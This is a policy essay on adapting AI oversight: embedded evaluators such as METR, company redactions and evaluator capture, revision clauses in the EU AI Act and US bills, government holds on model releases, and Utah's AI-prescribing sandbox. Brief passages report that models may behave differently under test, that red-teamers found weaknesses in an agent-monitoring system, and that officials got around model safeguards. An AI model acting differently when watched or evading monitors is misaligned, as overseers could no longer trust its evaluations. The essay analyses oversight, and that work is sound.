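Whether a test should measure a model's best performance or its reliability depends on the decision it will inform. A criminal who uses a model to break into a network can try ten times and needs to succeed only once, so three successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones is already worrying. A company that uses one AI system to monitor another needs the monitor to work nearly every time. Developers should judge dangerous abilities by a model's best results over many attempts, and safeguards by their worst results.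 Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and running more tests would not correct for that.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers test their own models, and their obligations depend on the results. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company admit *embedded evaluators*, outside teams with ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting them regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported the proposal, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

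METR, the nonprofit that had criticized Anthropic's first Risk Report, received this kind of access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or a little more than half a year's work for one person.

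That was still far more than METR usually gets before a release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) cautioned that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Outsiders have also tested the companies' safeguards by trying to defeat them. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. This work may be more useful to a developer than a judgement about overall risk, because it identifies specific faults to fix.

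Anthropic chooses whom to invite. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator needs expertise and should not own shares in the company it evaluates. METR has no obvious financial conflict. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes considerable free use of the companies' models. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, but donors cannot give it access to a company's internal data.

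### Who controls the published evidence

METR discloses the terms of its reviews. The companies' rights have varied a good deal, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* and later reviews show:

| Review in 2026 | What METR could examine | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (February–March) | The most capable internal models, including their written reasoning | Which non-public evidence appeared, with no editorial control |
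| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September) | Each model for ten business days, plus some company information | The text of the summary, which METR then signed off |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report (October) | The internal version of the report | Anything, including whether the review appeared at all |
| Speed of Anthropic's research (November) | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it was missing |

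*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not use its veto in October and redacted nothing. In November it used these rights and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

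Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anyone worried about a race between AI companies has reason to take that seriously, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could make the race worse. But a company would also want to keep the same information from competitors for commercial reasons, and readers cannot judge how much of the missing material was dangerous. Sharing secrets with an outside organisation carries some risk too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

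It helps if the reviewer can comment on each redaction. In March, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It thought that publishing the passages would have hurt the company somewhat without much improving the public's understanding. It also noted that one passage Anthropic had withheld to protect intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

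A reviewer who has seen both the private and public versions of a report can also warn readers when the public one is misleading. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had seen both versions, told readers that the public one understated the acceleration.

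### Whether access leads to capture

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

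An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. Much of the value of METR's work comes from seeing what other researchers cannot, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to grant that access again. This can affect the results even if nobody lies, because an evaluator might give the company the benefit of the doubt on one ambiguous finding to keep its access for the next, more important one.

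The company's choice of evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of a serious accident at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 per cent. Their average is 5 per cent, but a company that knows their views and invites the most lenient evaluator will get an honest estimate of 2 per cent. Critics distrusted the deer counts at Pinedale for a similar reason.

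METR's record does not fit the simplest version of the capture argument. In May, METR publicly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic later gave METR more access. But METR agreed with Anthropic in May and again in November that the risk of catastrophe was low, which may have been correct. The harder test will come when an embedded evaluator decides, shortly before a launch, that the risk is too high.

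*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists could then check the evaluators' judgement, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying. A company would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra also thinks companies' claims about keeping control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so outside teams should propose hypotheses about the risks and look for ways to test them, much as Holling and Walters wanted managers to do.

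Anthropic's redactions six weeks later showed how much this remedy depends on the company's consent. METR could tell readers that important evidence was missing, but readers could not use that evidence to check METR's judgement. Under a stronger arrangement, someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator, set the redaction rules before work began, and guarantee access for several years whatever the evaluator found. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's say over who reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports is a small step towards this, though the Trust is part of the company's governance.

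Publicly funded evaluators also depend on developers for access. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. A bank, by contrast, cannot send its supervisors away after a critical report, because they have a legal right to be there.

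## AI laws with revision clauses in the European Union and the United States

AI evaluators will have a comparable right only if a law gives it to them, but laws are harder to revise than company policies. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years. Legislators made their first substantive amendment to the EU's AI Act almost two years after it entered into force in August 2024.

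Many AI laws contain a *revision clause*, a provision that requires or permits the law's own review or amendment. These clauses vary in strength. A duty to review requires officials to examine a rule by a set date, but they may leave it unchanged. A power to amend lets officials change part of a law without new legislation, though they may never use it. An automatic change takes effect without any further decision when a date arrives or an indicator reaches a certain value.

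### How the EU can change its rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning they could do large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results and how many businesses use it.

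A model that crosses the threshold acquires these duties automatically, but the threshold does not change automatically. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission would do so through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) objects within a few months. It can use the same procedure to change the list of high-risk uses of AI, within limits, but only legislators can change the list of banned practices.

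The Act as passed in 2024 also requires several reviews. Each year the Commission must consider whether either list needs to change. It must evaluate parts of the Act by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat both evaluations every four years. The Act does not specify which findings would oblige the Commission to propose an amendment.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works on a shorter cycle. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and record what it changed and why. It must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and send them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.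 This is frequent enough to be useful for frontier AI, but the company reassesses its own framework, as Anthropic does under its own policy.

### Why a threshold based on computing power goes out of date

Legislators chose computing power partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Models that took more computing power to train have also tended to be more capable.

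This relationship changes as training methods improve. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a developer who wants to match a model that once took *C* operations will need only

*C* / *g*ᵗ

operations after *t* years. In Anthropic's example, methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model from 2024 with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026 and 1.2 × 10²³ in 2028. The second figure is roughly one-eightieth of the legal threshold, so the law would presume nothing about a model as capable as those that legislators had in mind.

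Meanwhile, companies keep buying more chips, so more models exceed 10²⁵ operations, including some that are no longer near the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict and too lax at the same time, and raising or lowering it would correct one error but worsen the other.

Some abilities also come from outside the training run. A model can do better on hard problems by reasoning for longer before answering, which uses computing power after release. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities with far less training. Legislators can count reinforcement learning towards the training compute total, as some American proposals do, but an operation used for it may add more or less ability than one used for pretraining. In Kaplan's comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite a worse pretraining loss.

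*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls computing power an imperfect proxy for these reasons. It proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Until then, a threshold can still serve as a first screen for which developers must test their models. A threshold that is too low creates unnecessary work for some developers, but one that is too high could mean that nobody is required to examine a dangerous model. Legislators therefore have reason to set it low and let developers apply for exemptions, as the EU's procedure does.

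### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold in the Act's first two years. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the Omnibus, which legislators passed through the ordinary procedure, as the first substantive amendment to the Act.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply. These rules cover systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into other products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus banned more kinds of AI, made it easier to process personal data to detect bias, and gave the AI Office a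 larger role in enforcement.

The delay did not apply to frontier models. When negotiators reached their agreement in May, the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the AI Office would still start enforcing the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as one reason for the delay that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply. The reason was sensible, but legislators ended up revising the high-risk rules before anyone could observe their effects. They had learned something useful about how long it takes to prepare for a rule, but not whether the rule will reduce harm.

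The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start automatically on a set date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something closer to a trigger, under which the rules would start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case it never did. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and the Commission cannot postpone it by withholding a decision. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies do not know how to follow and passing another amendment.

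### Annual recommendations and outside audits in the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. These reviews are more frequent than most of the EU's, but the legislature, not the department, decides whether to change the definitions. The recommendations concern who must follow the rules more than what the rules should require.

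Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, so a company can weaken its safeguards and still comply, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and report every year. The reports can show that a rule needs to change, but legislators would still have to amend the law.

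Illinois's SB 315 adds a new source of evidence, annual independent audits beginning in 2028. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies these audits as the main feature that distinguishes the law from those of California and New York. California's first recommendations are due a year before the audits start, so the state will at first have to rely on what companies publish and the incidents they report. Audits would be more useful for revising the law if auditors looked for problems that every company had in common. An auditor who checks only compliance would give a clean report to a company that follows its framework perfectly, even if the framework misses an important risk.

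### Releases that the federal government held back

The federal government acted much faster than any state, without a statute written for the purpose. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the order described participation as voluntary and that the framework was not yet fully developed.

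Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within days the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). As a further reason, a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response to the government's concerns had damaged the government's trust in the company (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

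On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. In OpenAI's case, the government had made a request rather than issued an order. OpenAI agreed but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts may be technically true, since a company that accepts a request needs no formal approval, but companies would have found it hard to tell how voluntary the process was.

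None of these reports describes a published test result or level of risk that would cause the government to hold back a model or allow its release. ARI complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Officials may have had good technical reasons that they could not disclose without helping attackers. But other developers could not learn from the June decisions what their own models would need to do to pass, and outsiders could not check whether the restrictions had reduced the danger. The government acted decisively in June 2026 without any published trigger, whereas the plan for the delta smelt had many numeric triggers but no assurance that anyone would act on them.

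### Who could change the rules under the federal proposals

Members of Congress, companies and advocacy groups have proposed replacing this discretion with a law. Four of their proposals divide the power to change the rules and the power to stop a model in different ways:

| Proposal in outline | Who could change the rules | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official, within limits set by Congress | The Secretary of Commerce |
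| Anthropic's leaked draft | Congress | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's November principles | A qualified agency for capability thresholds, with states free to go further | The government, through a defined process |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator, which could not reduce the level of protection | The government at first, then a court |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary could change the requirements through ordinary rulemaking, with public notice and comment.

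Each large developer would have to publish a framework that included criteria for updating it. These criteria would be closer to a decision rule than anything in the scheduled reviews of the EU's Act, although the developer would write them. The largest developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence on finding that technological change had made its methods obsolete. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises it for not fixing a single testing method in law. Verifiers could improve their tests as models changed, without waiting for Congress.

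The bill is much less flexible about which models it covers. Its training threshold starts at 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary would have to review that figure and the financial thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model from 2026 with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2028. Congress would have to pass another law to bring the new model under the Act. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must choose thresholds that include every model posing a catastrophic risk, but could not lower them when smaller training runs became dangerous. This makes it easier to release developers from the law than to add them, the reverse of the duck programme's rule.

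One reason to restrict the power in this way is that small companies should not have to worry that an official will suddenly impose duties designed for the largest laboratories. But the financial thresholds already protect small companies from the heaviest obligations. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion.

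Anthropic's draft would give officials less room to adapt. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's, and a revenue test of $500 million. The lower compute threshold could cover more models, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override many state laws on frontier AI. Only Congress could strengthen the draft's requirements if they proved too weak.

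The FRONTIER Act would override much of the same state law. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the Act's targets. States could still regulate other matters, such as child protection and their own agencies' use of AI. Companies would benefit from a single set of rules, but there would be less opportunity to compare different approaches. For example, if Illinois required outside audits and California did not, legislators might learn from the difference, though companies operating in both states would make the comparison harder to interpret.

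ARI would let states go further than federal law. Its regulator could strengthen standards at each review but could not reduce the public's safety margin. A developer might still get a simpler rule if better science showed that the change was equally safe. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This deadline would force legislators to examine the results, but it would also let opponents end the law by blocking its renewal, even if it was working well.

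### Who could block a model, and when

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human oversight. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing and then go to court.

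Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, so officials who used the power would have to disclose much of what was missing in June, at least to the developer and Congress. The bill would also prevent federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. It is less clear what would happen if they gave a different national security reason.

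According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) and other reports, Anthropic's draft uses similar figures for casualties and damage but would require the Commerce Department to seek a federal court order. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thinks the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act, but considers it much weaker overall.

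Both bills put the trigger close to the point of disaster, as Oregon complained the Columbia River salmon plan did. A stolen model may be impossible to recover, so a power that begins only when harm is imminent could come too late. But a government that can stop any model it considers worrying could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Requiring strong evidence for a long ban and weaker evidence for a short one would address both concerns better than requiring the same high standard for every ban. ARI proposes something like this, with emergency orders that would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

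In November, Amodei argued for a power that could apply earlier. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the proposal would let the government block commercial releases, internal use and even training if they presented an "unacceptable risk to the public". Government agencies or organisations they licensed would test the models, and a defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, report serious incidents, and accept embedded evaluators.

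Amodei also wanted a waiting period before companies could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the proposed legal minimum was 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model and needs that model to start building the next one. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

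To manage the overall pace of progress, Amodei preferred capability thresholds run by a qualified agency to a cap on the computing power used for research. Parekh explains that thresholds would reward companies for improving their safeguards, because a model could pass if its safety and security were good enough. Parekh thinks that thresholds combined with the power to stop training would amount to something close to a licence to train. The agency would also have to measure capabilities well enough to defend its decisions, which is harder than counting computing operations.

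The principles differ sharply from the draft that had leaked six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz reported that Amodei now wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the law. The change was not a complete reversal, since Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explaining that the draft left out some of the company's newer ideas because it was still working out whether they could become law. But the draft would have prevented states from acting in the meantime, which was a poor way to leave room for those ideas.

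### Industry drafting and government expertise

Anthropic's draft gave critics a concrete example of how capture might begin. A company that writes the first version of a bill can decide which questions legislators argue about and leave out powers that nobody notices are missing, such as the power to set standards for evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That condition prevents an obvious bribe, but a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. At Pinedale, gas companies had likewise developed the table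 of triggers and responses, and it proved hard to force them to drill less.

Karpf (2026) objects more broadly, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic should not set the pace even if Amodei's concerns are genuine, because it is winning the commercial race it wants to slow. Amodei acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. In November he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, but this answers the accusations only if the companies do not control the resulting rules.

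Anthropic also had a less cynical reason to want judges involved, since the government had shut down two of its models in June without publishing any criteria. Any company, careful or reckless, could want protection from that, so the provision on courts alone does not prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid regulation. The ban on setting standards is harder to defend on those grounds, because Congress could have limited the government's emergency powers and still let the department improve the tests.

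People who want industry to have a large role reply that the government does not know enough. Developers have the models, the data and most of the researchers who understand them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, says the bill would draw on the expertise and greater capacity of the industry's specialists while the Commerce Department set licensing criteria. Otherwise, the department might write detailed technical rules that are wrong from the start, or take so long that the models change before the rules are finished.

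This is a strong reason to consult companies, but a weaker reason to let them write the rules. ARI distinguishes giving input on standards from writing them, and would have only the government write them. Duck hunting is regulated in much the same way, with the flyway councils advising the Fish and Wildlife Service, which makes the decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can acquire enough expertise to test frontier models.

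Besides expertise, an agency needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, would have to test every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A staff shortage would therefore weaken the rule without anyone deciding to relax it, much as missing data would have let ranchers continue grazing under the Bureau of Land Management's 2006 proposal. The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raises the problem of capacity for the other main bill.

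Private verifiers could supply some of that capacity, but most of the industry does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government assessments might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. ARI proposed starting with government examiners and adding private ones only after officials certified that enough qualified verifiers existed. The government would always conduct some examinations itself so that it could check the private verifiers' work. Developers would pay for examinations through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one company. These safeguards would reduce the financial pressure on verifiers, but Congress would have to fund the public examiners every year.

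None of the four proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still before a House committee in September. Anthropic promised to revise its draft after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed.

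## Regulatory sandboxes

Legislators who want to revise an AI law seldom have evidence of how a different rule would work. A regulatory sandbox can provide some if the regulator treats each firm's trial as an experiment and not just as a temporary exemption.

### Britain's financial sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the first sandbox in 2016. A firm applies with a new product and a plan for testing it on real customers. The FCA looks for products that are genuinely innovative, could benefit consumers, and would be hard for the firm to test under the ordinary rules. It may then give the firm a restricted licence, guidance on how the rules apply, or a waiver of a particular rule. The firm tests the product with safeguards for its customers, then reports the results to the FCA.

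Other governments copied the idea quickly. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted sandboxes in 57 countries.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on what the British sandbox achieved. Firms entered the sandbox at different times, so the study could compare those that had already entered with those that had not. After entry, firms raised 15 per cent more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half. They also survived more often and took out more patents.

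Selection may explain some of this, since the FCA chooses promising firms. The staggered entry reduces that problem, because later entrants were also good enough to get in, but a firm may apply just when it is about to grow anyway. A real effect is also plausible. The economists explained on VoxEU, a policy website, that new financial firms struggle to raise money because investors know less about the product than its founders do and cannot be sure how regulators will treat it. Admission to the sandbox may reassure investors on both counts.

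All of these are benefits to firms. Hellmann and colleagues also found benefits beyond the firms that took part, but they too studied the industry rather than the regulator. A sandbox could help start-ups raise a great deal of money without improving any rules, so to find out whether the FCA had learned anything, a researcher would need to know which rules it changed, kept or dropped because of a trial, and whether consumers were better off.

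### From application to exit in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a sandbox for any AI product that conflicts with a state rule. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the process. A firm explains what its product does, who would use it and which rule blocks it. If the product is medical, outside clinicians and a working group from the state's medical board review the proposal, and most applicants have to revise it several times. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, which sets out limits, safeguards and the data the firm must report.

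A trial lasts up to 12 months. The office can grant up to two extensions of the same length, and it can end a trial at any time for any reason. When the trial ends, the old rule applies again. The office reports its findings to the legislature every year and may recommend a new law, but only legislators or the responsible agency can change the rule, and neither has to act on the findings.

The first prescribing trial began in January 2026. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In return for safeguards, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).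 A second company, Legion Health, later received permission to renew some psychiatric prescriptions.

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a trial in which AI can start a treatment as well as renew one. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI then chooses a treatment from a list of approved creams and gels. It may not prescribe anything taken by mouth, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

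ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a program with three stages. In the first, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician checks a monthly 10 per cent sample, plus every case with a side effect or a referral. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a single physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the state's account matches the company's.

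### What 100 patients can show

Suppose the AI makes a harmful error in a share *p* of cases, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The table applies this to the first two stages of the Nolla and Legion trials, counting one prescription per patient. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives Legion's numbers.

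| Cases with no error | Error rate that could still be true | Chance of never seeing an error that occurs in 1 case in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | Up to 3.0% | 61% |
| 250 (Legion, first stage) | Up to 1.2% | 29% |
| 500 (Nolla, second stage) | Up to 0.6% | 8% |
| 1,000 (Legion, second stage) | Up to 0.3% | Under 1% |

A perfect record with Nolla's first 100 patients would therefore be consistent with a harmful error in about one prescription in 34. For some groups of patients, it would be almost no evidence of safety. The AI works partly from photographs, so it might do worse on some skin types. If only five of the 100 patients have a particular skin type, five correct prescriptions are consistent with an error rate of up to 45 per cent for that group.

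Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the trial. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This is far more data than the first stage of the trial will produce, but it comes from the company, and a trial is partly meant to check such figures.

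To move to the next stage in Utah, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If officials apply the agreement threshold to 100 prescriptions, an AI with a true agreement rate of 90 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of passing, while one with a rate of 96 per cent has about a 79 per cent chance. The threshold is therefore quite good at stopping a mediocre system but much worse at detecting rare harm. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients.

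Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription is right. In Doctronic's trial, the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, the figure rose to 97 per cent after a second physician reviewed the cases. The trial would therefore fail a 95 per cent threshold after the first review but pass it after the second. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, so some of the disagreement was ordinary variation between doctors. A regulator needs to decide whose opinion counts before it sees the data, because otherwise it can choose the definition that gives the answer it wants.

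The thresholds for the trials are also hard to reconcile. Legion must reach more than 98 per cent agreement over 250 cases and then 99 per cent over 1,000, although it only renews prescriptions that a clinician has written. The state says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one, yet it set a lower threshold and a shorter first stage for Nolla, whose AI starts treatments. This is probably because a mistake with an acne cream usually does little damage. That is a fair reason for looser requirements in this trial, but they would be a poor precedent for the next company that wants its AI to start a treatment.

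### Results that would restore full review

If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, or if there is a critical system failure or data breach, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, stop automated prescribing and go back to having physicians review every case. These steps are set in advance, so they follow without debate. As with the duck rules, officials have made the limits easier to tighten than to relax, because relaxing them requires good results and written approval.

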